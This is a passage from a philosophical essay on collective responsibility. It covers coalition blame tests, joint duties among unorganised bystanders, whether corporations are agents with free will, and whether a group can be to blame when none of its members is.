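- the members of C could each have chosen an action such that φ is false on *every* play in which they all choose those actions.

The grandfather is blamable for the girl's death because she survives in every play in which he hides the gun, whatever people outside the coalition do.

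At the well, each of the three walkers could come or stay away, and all three stayed away.

| Coalition | Could its members have guaranteed a rescue? |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No |
| Eric, Fiona or George alone | No, because the other two might stay away |
| Any two of them | Yes, if both come |
| All three | Yes, if at least two come |

So the three pairs and the trio pass, and no single walker does.

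The test can find a pair blamable without showing which member was at fault. Suppose Eric had run to the well and shouted for help while the others stayed away. Hannah would still have died, and the pair of Eric and Fiona would still pass the test. Under an axiom Naumov and Tao call Fairness, a coalition that is blamable for φ on one play is blamable on every play where φ is true. The test is also very strict, since a strategy must always work to count. If the rope might snap, however rarely, no coalition is blamable for leaving Hannah in the well.

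### Bystanders

Suppose we add Debra, who has never been near the woods, to Eric and Fiona. Together the three still count as blamable for Hannah's death, because Eric and Fiona could have saved her whatever Debra did. Under another axiom, Monotonicity, if a coalition is blamable for something, so is every larger coalition that contains it. The coalition of Eric, Fiona and Hannah is therefore also blamable for Hannah's death, even though she is the victim.

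Naumov and Tao (2018) defend this in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* by appealing to ordinary English. A headline that blames millennials for the decline of American cheese doesn't imply that no millennial likes it. That is true of headlines, but Debra could fairly object to being on the list.

An obvious repair is to require that a coalition be *minimal*, so that it would no longer pass if we removed anyone from it. This excludes Debra and Hannah. But it also excludes the trio of Eric, Fiona and George, because any two of them pass without the third, although most people hold all three responsible. It seems better to ask who belongs to *at least one* minimal coalition, which gives us only Eric, Fiona and George. The idea is the same as in the NESS test, except that it concerns what people could have done together rather than what they did.

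### Two doors

Suppose a child is in a burning storeroom with two identical doors. Ines and Omar are in separate corridors, and each can turn a switch to "left" or "right". A door opens only if both of them choose it. They can't communicate, they have one try, and neither has any reason to prefer one door. Ines chooses left, Omar chooses right, and the child dies.

The pair passes the coalition test, since either "both left" or "both right" would have saved the child. The pair is also minimal. Yet Ines and Omar did everything anyone could ask of them.

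Naumov and Tao saw a related problem. In their example, a truck with failed brakes approaches a crossing. A car driver can avoid a collision by speeding up if the truck is slow, or by slowing down if it is fast, but she can't tell its speed. She slows down, the truck turns out to be slow, and they collide. She had a strategy that would have worked, so she is blamable under the original test, though she had no way to know which one it was.

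Their revised version adds a set of possible starting states, here "truck slow" and "truck fast", and specifies which of them each person can't tell apart. A coalition is blamable only if a single strategy would have prevented the outcome in every starting state that the coalition couldn't distinguish from the real one. The driver had no such strategy. If her car had been self-driving and had received the truck's speed by radio, the car would have been blamable.

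This is an improvement, but it doesn't resolve the case of Ines and Omar. They know everything about the doors, so there is only one starting state to consider, and "both left" works in it. But they lack a way to settle on the same plan, and the revised test doesn't require one.

The revised test also pools the members' knowledge, so a coalition can tell two states apart if any one member can. For example, a pedestrian may have timed the truck but have no way to tell the driver its speed. Together they know the speed, so under this test the pair is blamable for the collision, although the pedestrian couldn't act and the driver didn't know what to do.

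### Strangers in a subway car

Sometimes people don't need to settle on a plan because what to do is obvious. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest beats and strangles the smallest in full view of the other five, who do nothing, and the victim dies after about five minutes. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could have, without serious injury to themselves. Held considered the five responsible together. Any reasonable person could see that somebody had to restrain the attacker, and it hardly mattered how they divided the task.

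The coalition test gives the wrong result here because it requires a guarantee of success, and success was only very probable. Held's own reasoning seems sounder, since nobody would accept "it might not have worked" as an excuse for standing by.

Lawford-Smith (2012) reports in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* that Held also argued that a random collection of people may be blameworthy for not forming the kind of group that could act. Ines and Omar are still blameless, since they had no way to form a group.

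Lawford-Smith finds two difficulties in the proposal. First, a group that doesn't exist yet can't have a duty, so the duty to organise must fall on people as individuals, because of the good they could do if they were organised. Second, nobody can organise alone, so we have to ask again when people who are not organised are able to do something together.

The second difficulty depends on what Lawford-Smith thinks each member of an *organised* group ought to do. In her example, a removal company's men have dropped a piano on a child. If there are four men and all are needed to lift it, each ought to do his share unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others won't. If there are eight men and any four could lift it, each ought to help unless he reasonably believes that enough others will. Each man should push regardless of what he believes about the others only if every push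 eases the child's suffering a little.

If the same rule covers organising, a stranger who reasonably believes that the others won't join in is excused from organising, and also from trying to get them to organise, and so on. This regress is less troubling in practice, because the early steps take little effort. Any one of Held's five could have shouted "Help me hold him!" without knowing what the others would do.

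### Being ready to act

The rule about reasonable belief faces a problem when the first step is dangerous. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, imagines that only the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards can remove him, by killing him together, and that surveillance stops them from planning it. A guard who starts an attempt that nobody joins will suffer horribly. No guard can be confident that the others would join, or that they wouldn't. Under Lawford-Smith's rule, each guard ought to act, because he doesn't reasonably believe that the others will fail to join. Aas thinks this asks too much of a single guard, but that the guards as a group still ought to kill Caligula.

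Aas therefore changes what each member owes. She must either do her part, or be reasonably unsure that the others will act but ready to act if she becomes sure enough. Any guards who only seem decent and would lose their nerve have failed in this duty even though nobody tests them, while those who really are ready have fulfilled it.

This helps with Vera and Anton at the girder. If both were callous, neither was ready to help the other lift it. That is a fault in each of them, and it doesn't depend on the other's character.

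Being ready must mean more than "I will if you will", because two people can both say this sincerely without either moving. Robert Goodin, whom Aas follows here, proposed a second clause: "and I will if it is true that you will if I will". Suppose Vera and Anton each commit to both clauses. Anton's first clause makes it true that he will lift if Vera does. That triggers Vera's second clause, so she lifts. By the same reasoning, Anton lifts too.

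On Aas's account, a group has a duty to do something if its members ought to be ready in this way and their readiness would be reasonably likely to lead to the act. This makes ability a matter of degree. With two doors, Ines and Omar have a one in two chance of opening one if they choose at random. With a hundred doors, the chance would be one in a hundred, and it would be silly to say they ought to have opened one. But under the coalition test they would be equally blamable in both cases.

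### Thinking as "we"

Suppose now that the two doors are not equally good. In an example from Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Agnetha and Benny reach a burning building from opposite sides. One child is in one room and two are in another. They can save whoever is in a room only if both go there, and they can't communicate. The number of children saved depends on their choices as follows:

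| | Benny goes to the two children | Benny goes to the one child |
|---|---|---|
| **Agnetha goes to the two children** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agnetha goes to the one child** | 0 | 1 |

Clearly, Agnetha and Benny should save the two children. But if Agnetha asks only "What should *I* do?", the answer depends on what Benny will do, and his answer depends on what she will do. Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game, and standard game theory doesn't settle which room either player should choose.

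Agnetha might assume that Benny is equally likely to go to either room. Then she can expect to save 0.5 × 2 = 1 child by going to the room with two children, and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by going to the other room. But Benny can do the same sum, and she knows it, so she should think him more likely to go to the room with two children. Blomberg and Petersson object that this conclusion contradicts her initial assumption.

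The contradiction may be less damaging than they think. If p is the probability that Benny goes to the two children, Agnetha should go there whenever 2p is greater than 1 − p, that is, whenever p is more than a third. She doesn't need to know p exactly, but she does need some reason to think it is more than a third. She can't get one just by trying to predict what Benny will do, because he is trying to predict what she will do.

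Blomberg and Petersson's solution is that each of them can ask "What should *we* do?" The best answer is to save the two children, and each can then work out their own part. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, calls this *we-reasoning* and bases an account of shared duties on it. In one example, two people find a hiker trapped under a tree that they can only lift together. If each reasons "I ought to lift if the other does", neither has a definite duty to do anything, but if each starts from the best thing they could do together, both should start lifting.

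In Perth in 2014, dozens of commuters tilted a train to free a man who was stuck between it and the platform. A commuter who considered only her own push could have argued that it would be unnecessary if enough others were pushing and useless if too few were. She would probably have been right that her push wouldn't make the difference, but nobody would have pushed if everyone had reasoned that way.

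On Schwenkenbecher's account, people have a duty together if each of them, thinking conscientiously:

- has reason to believe that the joint option is morally best;
- has reason to include it among the options;
- has reason to work out her own part from it, and is able to do so;
- has no overriding duty, is not unduly burdened, and is jointly capable of the task with the others.

"Has reason" refers to the evidence people have, not to all the facts. If one hiker has no evidence that the other's help would make a rescue possible, the two may have no joint duty until the other hiker says something. Ines and Omar each have reason to think that opening a door together is best, but neither can work out which switch position is their part. Schwenkenbecher allows that the chance of failing to coordinate may be high enough to excuse people, which seems right for Ines and Omar.

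Her account makes the duty depend on how each person ought to reason. Blomberg and Petersson think this connection is too close. On their view, Agnetha and Benny need only be *capable* of seeing the situation as a group would and of thinking about what they should do together. The duty is theirs as a pair, and it doesn't imply that either of them has a duty to reason in this way. Blomberg and Petersson can therefore say that a pair who never thought as a "we" still failed to do what they ought to have done, though it is less clear what either person did wrong individually.

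### Can a crowd try?

All these accounts assume that several people can have an ability together. In 2015 Lawford-Smith denied this, at least for the kind of ability that duties require. In her view, that kind of ability requires being able to try, and only a single agent, whether a person or an organisation, can try to do anything. If she is right and "ought" implies "can", no set of people who aren't organised can have a duty.

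Blomberg and Petersson reply that several people can try to do something together if each tries to do their part. Aas had defended this idea with a group of beachgoers who can reach a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. They talk frantically and look for a way, but the swimmer drowns before they find one. The beachgoers seem to have tried to save the swimmer. This can't mean that each individually tried to, because each knew that she couldn't do it alone. Each tried to help, but a person can help someone win a race without trying to win it herself. Aas concludes that the group was trying, and that its trying may consist simply in each member's being ready to act if the others do.

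The argument depends a good deal on the word "they", but the reply to Lawford-Smith doesn't. Whether or not a crowd can try in its own right, we can ask what would have happened if each member had tried to do her part. The subway passengers would very probably have stopped the attacker, and this is enough to undermine the excuse that they couldn't have.

### Fifty philosophers playing darts

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, thinks that we shouldn't use trying to test what people are able to do together. People who buy milk are able, together, to standardise its price, though few of them have thought about the market. Humanity is able to make the planet uninhabitable without anyone trying to. For the same reason, she objects to Schwenkenbecher's definition of *joint ability*, which requires that people be able to combine their acts intentionally. Some outcomes might come about only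 if people don't think about their combined effect, just as a person may fall asleep only by not trying to.

Under Collins's definition, a group that isn't an agent is able to produce an outcome if each member is able to behave in a way that forms part of a pattern that would robustly secure the outcome. She gives three reasons for attributing this ability to the group itself: the outcome depends on how the members' acts fit together, other people could have done the same things, and the ability helps explain the outcome. For instance, it helps explain why there is a path through a forest that no walker planned and none could have cleared alone.

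The word "robustly" rules out flukes. Suppose fifty people each throw a dart and all happen to hit the bull's-eye. They weren't able to do this together, because in most similar situations at least one of them would have missed. Even if each person hit the bull's-eye nine times out of ten, all fifty would hit it only about once in two hundred attempts.

Collins's definition is close to the coalition test, with "robustly" in place of "certainly", and it has the same difficulty with bystanders. Anna and Berta each know a different scandal, and the two scandals together would bring down the government. Carol, a third journalist, knows nothing. Collins accepts that Anna, Berta *and Carol* are able to bring down the government, where Carol's part is to stay out of the way. On her definition, Ines and Omar also seem able to open a door, since "both left" would reliably open it. If groups have abilities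 this easily, ability can't be the only thing that separates a blameworthy group from a blameless one.

Albertzart reverses the darts example by imagining a very large number of hopeless players who each throw one dart, where only one of them needs to hit the bull's-eye. If each has a 1% chance, at least one of 500 players will hit it more than 99% of the time. The outcome is robust, so on Collins's definition the players are able to bring it about. Albertzart thinks this is mere statistics. Someone who played the lottery forever would almost certainly win at some point, but we wouldn't credit her with the ability to pick the right numbers.

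On Albertzart's view, abilities belong to agents, who can choose whether to use them. Several people are not one agent and have no single will to choose with, so joint ability must be a *relation* between individuals. Hanno is able to dance a pas de deux with Jane, and Jane is able to dance one with Hanno, but the pair has no third ability of its own. Albertzart also restricts joint abilities to joint *actions*, such as carrying a table together. This excludes the darts players, the people who wear a path into a lawn, and presumably Carol.

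The exclusion seems right for "ability" in the ordinary sense, but not for blame. Suppose that a hostage will go free if anyone hits the bull's-eye, and that 500 clumsy people can't be bothered to throw. "None of us is able to hit it" would be a poor excuse, since at least one of them would almost certainly have hit it if they had all thrown. Albertzart can still blame each of them for not throwing, but then her notion of joint ability doesn't help explain why they are to blame.

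Her view has a more serious difficulty with unwilling partners. Hanno has no specific ability to dance with Jane if she is unwilling. Likewise, Vera has no specific ability to lift the girder with Anton if he doesn't care, and he has none if she doesn't. If "ought" implies this kind of "can" and both are callous, each one's indifference again excuses the other. Albertzart could say that duties require only a general ability, such as the ability to lift things with a suitable partner, but then the swimmer chained to the pier would have a duty to swim.

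### Could humanity have done otherwise?

The accounts differ most over very large groups. Humanity passes the coalition test easily, because a coalition of everyone on Earth has no outsiders who could spoil its plans and knows whatever any human being knows. So if any combination of human choices would have prevented climate change, humanity is blamable for it. But by the same test, humanity is also blamable for the theft of John's lunch, since it includes Kurt, who could have left the lunch alone. Asking who belongs to a minimal coalition makes the result less absurd, since that coalition would leave out newborn babies, who couldn't have contributed to any solution. But it would still include a vast number of people who have very little in common.

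Collins agrees that humanity is probably able to halt global warming, but denies that it has a *duty* to. She argues that only something that can make decisions can have a duty, and that unorganised groups can't make decisions. Her reason for the first premise is that the point of a duty is to guide action. If aliens broadcast the command "Halt climate change!" through a giant loudspeaker, no listener could act on it as it stood, because halting climate change is far more than she can do. Her reason for the second is that even if every human being decided to halt climate change, there would be billions of individual decisions but none made by humanity, because each person would have had the final say only over her own.

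The premise about decisions is harder to accept for two people than for eight billion. Agnetha and Benny can act on the instruction "Save the two children!" Collins limits her conclusion to very large groups and grants that joint duties may be more plausible for two people. She reports that Schwenkenbecher largely agrees about the large cases, since Schwenkenbecher says in a later book that ordinary citizens' duties over problems such as world poverty will often be collective only in a very weak sense. Blomberg and Petersson also doubt that conclusions about a burning building carry over to global warming, where people can't identify one another, no single contribution is necessary, and there is no agreement about what each person should do.

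Aas is more willing to extend duties to large groups. He thinks even the people of the world may together have a duty, if their readiness to act would be likely enough to lead to action. If poor communication stands in the way, being ready includes being willing to improve it. Lawford-Smith argues that the German army was unable to overthrow Hitler, because any soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informant and died for it. Aas answers that the officers may have been able to make conspiracy possible, for instance by giving up a code of honour that forbade them to lie. If they could have done that, and if it wasn't too dangerous to ask of them, the army could have acted.

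Albertzart uses a similar idea to explain why people say that "we" can stop climate change, though she thinks humanity has no such joint ability. She thinks they may mean an *iterated* ability, an ability to create another ability. A violin teacher can't make a beginner play well today, but she can teach him to play. Likewise, smaller groups of people may be able to set up an organisation that could then act on the climate. On this view, responsibility depends on who was in a position to build such an organisation, and the diplomats at the failed Copenhagen climate summit in 2009 were far more able to do so than someone who merely booked a flight that year.

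## Can an organisation do otherwise?

An organisation, unlike humanity as a whole, has a procedure for turning many people's opinions into a single decision. The organisation can reach a decision that none of those people supports. Christian List and Philip Pettit based their case for treating some organisations as agents on this fact, and illustrated it with a board of three directors.

A board has to decide whether its firm should install a new safety device. The directors agree that it should if and only if the danger is serious, the device works, and the firm can bear the cost. Each director thinks one of these conditions fails, but they disagree about which.

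| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Can the firm bear the cost? | Should the firm install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes only on whether to install the device, the directors unanimously vote no. If it uses what List and Pettit call the premise-based procedure, voting on the three conditions and accepting whatever follows, it has to install the device, though every director thinks it shouldn't. Two boards whose directors hold the same opinions can therefore reach opposite decisions by using different procedures.

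The problem is a general one. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, when questions are logically connected, no rule for combining the members' opinions can meet four conditions at once. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, lists them:

- The rule works for any consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- The group ends up with complete and consistent opinions.
- Every member's opinion has the same weight.
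- The group's view on a question depends only on the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

The premise-based procedure violates the last condition, because it ignores what the directors think about installing the device. The board could demand a larger majority instead. With four connected questions, a rule that requires more than three-quarters of the votes always gives consistent results. But all three directors would then have to agree, and this board would have no view on the danger, the cost or whether the device works.

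List and Pettit infer that we can't reduce a group's attitudes to its members' attitudes in any simple way. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that their argument is invalid. Anyone who has the table and knows the board's procedure can work out its decision. But "the firm decided to install the device" can't be shorthand for what the directors wanted, since none of them wanted it.

A voting rule alone doesn't make a firm an agent. According to Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, an agent has purposes, forms reliable representations of its surroundings, and acts on them to achieve its purposes. A firm meets this test, and so does a robot he imagines, six inches high, that rolls around a table and sets fallen bottles upright. The robot goes wrong if the lights are off or someone shows it a photograph of a bottle, but it works reliably in normal conditions.

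Critics reply that a corporation is only a web of contracts, like a market, and that we speak figuratively when we say the market thinks banks are overvalued. Pettit answers that animals and trees both consist of cells, but the fact that trees aren't agents doesn't show that animals aren't. A corporation, unlike a market, has a structure for making decisions. That structure also lets a firm commit itself, so if its officers sign a loan agreement under its rules, shareholders can't later claim that the officers misread the firm's intentions. Pettit makes an exception for a body that simply follows one dictator, because it expresses the dictator's mind and has none of its own.

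In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) adds an argument from science like the one he uses to defend open options. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and some theorists of international relations treat states similarly. List thinks that if our best explanations can't do without group agents, we have good reason to believe they exist, though other considerations could still defeat that reason.

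### Puppets

A robot can be an agent, but nobody would blame it for breaking a bottle. In 2006 Ish Haji argued that groups face an "uphill battle" if responsibility requires them to be the *ultimate originators* of what they do. *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (Hess 2014) describes the worry that corporations are "effectively puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces".

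Hess answers that a corporation has its own "actional springs", as Haji calls them, such as beliefs and desires. It also has its own way of responding to reasons, much as Fischer and Ravizza require of a person with guidance control. A corporation can acquire a commitment by explicit decision, through specialised departments that each settle part of a question, or through habits that nobody chose. Suppose a company's new process damages a river. Records of the damage pile up, the costs reach one department after another, and staff respond piecemeal. After a few years the company has a habit of clean production, though nobody decided that it should. On Hess's account, the staff are acting on a corporate commitment if they would not have acted as they did without it, even if they do not know it exists.

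A firm differs from a puppet because it has reasons to respond to. This doesn't show that the firm is the ultimate source of those reasons, but no person is the ultimate source of theirs either. In *Do group agents have free will?*, List argues that nobody could control both an act and everything that led up to it, so requiring such control can't distinguish people from firms.

Kane requires only that a responsible person helped to form her character through earlier choices that nothing determined. *Responsibility of Groups* applies this idea to groups. A firm could meet a version of the requirement if its board chose the firm's present values when it could have chosen others. But the founders' choices also shape a firm, and the firm did not yet exist to make them.

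Lampert (2021) argues that a formal group agent must be a "wanton", Frankfurt's term for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which desires it has. This seems too sweeping, because a company that amends its charter so that it can no longer pursue profit at its workers' expense seems to care which goals it acts on.

### List's three conditions

Hess says little about whether a corporation could have done otherwise. List argues that a group agent can have free will in a more demanding sense, which requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He takes it as settled that firms, courts and states can be intentional agents, and he thinks most doubts about their free will are doubts about their intentional agency.

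He points to the choices groups face to show that they have alternatives. A state may launch a military operation or refrain, and a firm may enter a new market or stay out. The law requires a court to begin a trial without having decided whether to convict. In these cases, a group's own beliefs, goals and earlier decisions don't settle what it will do, so both options are possible for it in the same sense that Nora could have ordered tea.

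However, the members' opinions may settle the decision in advance. Suppose all three directors arrive at the meeting with their minds made up. On List's definition the board could still decide otherwise, because the definition holds fixed only facts about the board as a whole. This is partly right, since a company can hardly excuse a reckless decision by saying that its directors were too stubborn to make a better one. But the definition has a problem similar to the one raised by the tiny crack in Bob's phone, because it ignores the settled opinions of the people who make the decision.

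List admits in a note that individuals and groups don't form two cleanly separate levels, as mind and brain might, because both contain agents. He suggests ignoring a group's inner workings when we deal with it from outside, as in a lawsuit, and looking inside when we want to know how it runs. This explains when each description is useful, but not which one determines whether the group deserves blame.

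The philosopher Kokko raises a different objection to List's view of free will. If an agent's state leaves open what it will do, the result may be random, and the agent seems to have lost control. A board's decision need not be random, because the directors' votes settle what the board's own state leaves open, and directors vote for reasons. But this seems to put the directors in control, not the board.

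List's condition on causal control is supposed to prevent that conclusion. He holds that a group controls an action if its intention is the "difference-making cause" of the action, which requires two conditionals to be true:

- **Negative:** if the group's intention had been absent, and other things had been equal, the action would not have taken place.
- **Positive:** if the group's intention had been present in slightly different circumstances, and enough other things had been equal, the action would still have taken place.

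Suppose the board has voted on the conditions and resolved to install the device. Nobody would have ordered it without that resolution, but once it had passed, the firm would have installed the device even if Director A had come to think the cost was bearable.

List gives three reasons why the members' attitudes usually fail this test. Many different patterns of opinion can lead to the same decision, no single member need be pivotal, and, as with the board, the group may do something that no member personally favours.

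The board is a poor illustration of the claim about pivotal members. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so any director could have stopped the device by changing a yes to a no. List says that in such close votes the members' attitudes and the group's intention can both be difference-making causes, and that the group can have control even if its members have some too.

### Strategic voting

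Because one changed vote can reverse the result, a director who dislikes it has a reason to vote insincerely. Director A believes that the danger is serious, but if she votes that it isn't, only Director B will vote that it is, and the firm won't install the device.

Moen's case against group agents centres on the control members have over what the group decides. His example is a committee deciding whether to give an academic tenure, which depends on whether the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. If the members care most about the result, they will vote against tenure in a direct vote, and they will misreport their views on research and teaching under the premise-based procedure, where they vote on those two questions instead. If they care most about the reasons, they will report their views on research and teaching sincerely, and in a direct vote they will misreport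 their view on tenure to match. The result therefore depends on what the members care about and not on the rule, so Moen thinks we should explain what groups do by looking at their members. *Against Corporate Responsibility* (Moen 2024) concludes that members control how the group's attitudes form and are therefore responsible for what it does.

He assumes that the voters know how the others will vote, but this matters less than it might seem, because a director who opposes the device can vote no on every condition, and a no vote can never help it pass. The objection is strong against small boards, where everyone can see where each vote leads, but weaker against Hess's corporations, where people decide small parts of a question and may never see the whole.

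Moen's argument also leaves the firm with alternatives. If the directors can steer the firm towards either result, then the firm can produce either, and the dispute is only about who controls which one it produces.

### Which limits excuse an organisation?

Organisations often say they had no choice because their charter forbade the alternative, the law required what they did, competitors would have ruined them, or the staff wouldn't have obeyed.

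A charter can limit an organisation more strictly than a vow limits a person. Someone who has vowed never to lend money can still lend it. But as Collins and de Haan (2023) point out in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, an act belongs to a company only if the company's procedures and roles authorise it. Suppose a charity's charter gives nobody the power to spend money abroad. If a trustee sends the charity's money to a foreign hospital, the trustee has taken the money, and the charity has not made a donation. So in one sense the charity can't help the hospital. But this excuses it only if the trustees could not have amended the charter in time, or had no reason to think they would need to.

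Collins and de Haan examine limits that outsiders impose. Their starting point is Alfred Mele's story of Beth, a philosopher whose dean hires brainwashers to give her a colleague's obsession with work. Beth doesn't seem responsible for what she does as a result. They compare her with four organisations:

| Case | What outsiders imposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | An administrator made a production committee vote only on premises | The committee cut safety engineers' hours, delayed maintenance and raised output, and workers died |
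| **Disaster** | The founders of a mining company gave it three departments that communicated too slowly | Each department cut costs, a dam collapsed, and dozens of people died |
| **Minerals** | The founders of a phone company set it up to make a profit | The company could not make a profit without some minerals whose sale funds violence |
| **Labor** | The owners of an ethical clothing company sold shares to the public, which gave the company a legal duty to maximise profit | The company cut costs, and sweatshops entered its supply chain |

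Safety has the same structure as the board of three. Only the three measures together endangered the workers. Each member voted for just two of them, so nobody supported all three.

Collins and de Haan think that all four organisations are responsible, and they propose two principles to separate them from Beth. According to the Guarding Principle, manipulation excuses an agent that did everything we could reasonably expect it to do to avoid being manipulated. We can expect little of Beth, since deans rarely hire brainwashers. We can expect more of organisations, because they are made up of other agents and work among people with an interest in steering them. The organisations in Safety and Labor could have written their ethical commitments into their constitutions. Then the committee could not have voted to abandon safety, and the clothing company would have had to keep to its constitution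 while maximising profit. If the shareholders had demanded sweatshops anyway, the blame would have been theirs.

This is tracing applied to organisations. The clothing company may have had no acceptable alternative by the time it cut costs, but it had one earlier. The principle is less useful in Disaster and Minerals, where the organisations were new and had had little time to take precautions.

For those cases, Collins and de Haan rely on their Manipulation Principle, under which manipulation excuses an agent only if the features it imposed also determined the *manner* in which the agent acted. The phone company still had to decide how to produce its phones, whereas Collins and de Haan think Beth's brainwashing was too thorough to leave her any such discretion.

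That test seems too easy to pass. The woman who deflected the missile chose which part of Washington it would hit, but this didn't make her responsible for the city being hit. A phone company would be in her position if it could choose only *how* to use conflict minerals. If the company is responsible, a better reason is that it could have refused to use them at all, as Collins and de Haan accept, though it would have lost money and might have had to close.

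So the phone company is really pleading that doing otherwise was too much to ask, like the teacher who could have taken a £200 taxi. We don't usually expect people to die to avoid a wrong, but a company's survival matters less. List and Pettit hold that group agents aren't objects of moral concern in their own right. If they are right, closing would be too much to ask only because of its effects on people, such as workers who would lose their jobs. That could be a serious excuse for the clothing company, because the local community depends on it. The mining company has no such excuse, since it could have avoided the disaster within its budget.

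The same goes for most legal limits. The clothing company could have broken its duty to its shareholders. A legal duty rarely makes an act impossible, but it excuses an organisation when breaking the duty would place too great a burden on people, or when respect for the law matters more than the harm at stake.

An organisation can act only through its staff, so their disobedience limits it in a different way. Pettit considers a company that says it can't monitor its employees well enough to keep toxic food off the market. He answers that most companies have the resources to set up a proper monitoring system. If a company has the capacity to give itself a capacity, he says, it has that capacity. After one or two failures, it might plead that it needed more time, but it couldn't plead this over the longer run.

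This does not distinguish an ability from the ability to create one, which Albertzart would call an iterated ability. A company with no inspectors may be unable to stop today's shipment, but it is to blame because it could have hired inspectors earlier, when it had reason to. Pettit's allowance for time leads to much the same verdicts.

It also matters how common the disobedience is. On Hess's account, a corporation's commitments lie in what its members do, whatever they privately prefer. One employee who secretly skips an inspection has defied the company, but if everyone has skipped inspections for years, that is how the company behaves, and its written policy doesn't excuse the company.

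Pettit also imagines a corporation that says it can't make moral judgements. He thinks the claim defeats itself, because the corporation would need the concepts of right and wrong to make it. But a colour-blind man can truthfully say that he can't tell red from green. A better reply is that the corporation could set up a procedure for making such judgements, as many corporations already have.

### An owner who stands ready

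These limits all shape what an organisation does, whereas the limit in a Frankfurt case plays no part in what happens. Suppose a firm's three directors know that the workers are in danger and that the firm can afford the device. They vote unanimously against it because they would rather pay a larger dividend. Petra, who owns all the shares, wants the same result and would have intervened if they had been going to vote for the device. She does nothing, and the directors have no idea that she would have stepped in. Petra's position is more realistic than Black's, since a parent company can usually dismiss the directors of a firm it owns.

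She might have had either of two plans:

- **Cancelling:** if the board had approved the device, she would have cancelled the order the next morning.
- **Replacing:** if she had learned that two directors were going to vote for the device, she would have dismissed them before the vote and appointed two people who would vote as she told them.

| Petra's plan | Could any one director have voted for the device? | Could the board have approved it? | Could the firm have installed it? |
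|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacing | Yes | No | No |

If Petra planned to cancel the order, she is like the gunman who waited to see whether the poisoner would act. The board could have made the right decision, so the principle of alternative possibilities doesn't excuse it for the decision it made. Whether the board is also responsible for the missing device depends on whether an agent can be responsible for an outcome that a backup would have ensured anyway.

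If Petra planned to replace directors, the board's decision was inevitable. Any one director could have voted for the device, since she would have tolerated a lone dissenter, but no two could both have done so. As with the ten guests on the island, each director had an alternative but the board did not.

Frankfurt would presumably still blame the board, because it refused the device for its own reasons and Petra played no part. List's test for causal control is hard to reconcile with that verdict. If the board had not intended to refuse, Petra's new directors would have refused anyway, so the negative conditional seems false. The board would then lack control over its decision because of a plan that Petra never carried out. List could reply that a refusal dictated by Petra would not have been the company's own action, or that "other things being equal" tells us to leave Petra out. But if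 we leave her out, we also ignore the one fact that took away the board's alternative.

The reply about whose action it would have been is more promising. Pettit says that a body run by a dictator has no mind of its own, and Hess compares a commitment imposed on a corporation from outside to brainwashing or hypnosis. So the company could at least have avoided refusing *of its own accord*, which is the alternative that Capes finds for Jones. This alternative is less flimsy for the company, because Jones might have avoided his decision only by failing to twitch, whereas Petra would have acted because two directors had deliberately sided with the workers.

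Whether this alternative belonged to the board depends on when Petra would have stepped in. Suppose she steps in when she hears that two directors have told a friend in the corridor that they now favour the device. The two directors have changed their minds, but the board hasn't judged anything yet. Now suppose she waits until the board has taken a provisional vote in favour and is discussing it. As Moen reports, List and Pettit regard members who deliberate in this way as parts of a group mind reflecting on its own attitudes. On that view, the board itself would have turned towards the device before Petra overruled it.

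Arthur Applbaum's account of free agency suggests that Petra matters even though she never intervenes. As Lampert explains, Applbaum holds that an agent has external freedom only if no other person controls its choice of ends. A board that its owner can overrule at will seems to fail this test. But lacking this freedom needn't excuse anyone. A servant with an easygoing master is still to blame if he robs a neighbour for his own reasons.

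Pettit accepts Frankfurt's conclusion, but adds in a note that a responsible agent must have been able either to do the act unforced or to do whatever would have triggered the force. The board meets this condition because it refused unforced. But if Petra would have acted on the gossip from the corridor, someone who insists that blame requires a robust alternative will say that the directors are to blame for their votes, which each of them could have cast differently, but that the board is not to blame for its decision.

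## Can a group be to blame when none of its members is?

If Petra was ready to replace her directors, the directors may be to blame for their votes while the board isn't to blame for its decision. Philosophers have written more about the opposite case, in which a group is to blame for an outcome and none of its members is. They call this a responsibility void, or sometimes a gap. If voids exist, a group's responsibility can't simply be the sum of its members' responsibility.

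### Ms Borderline's tenure

David Copp (2006) gives the example of a tenure committee at a university that gives tenure to anyone who is excellent in research, teaching and service. The three committee members are split over Ms Borderline as the directors were over the safety device, so a majority supports her on every criterion, yet nobody thinks she should get tenure. The committee votes on the criteria and then on tenure itself, and she learns both results. The first vote leads her to expect tenure, and the second denies it. Copp holds that the committee wronged her although no member did, since each voted honestly. He adds that the university adopted its rules long before anyone studied such paradoxes, so nobody is to blame for the rules either.

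Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, points out that the committee could have avoided this complaint by announcing only the final result. He thinks the example works better with a rival candidate, Ms Secondbest. In this version, the committee votes only on the criteria and gives Ms Borderline tenure, though every member opposes it, and Ms Secondbest objects. Szigeti replies that either some individual is to blame or no one is. Ms Secondbest may still have a claim to some remedy, but people can have such claims even when nobody has done wrong.

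He also refuses to blame whoever wrote the rules. If the committee had voted on tenure alone, Ms Borderline could have complained that a majority found her excellent in every area. List and Pettit's theorem implies that no rule avoids all such conflicts, so the rule-makers had no better option.

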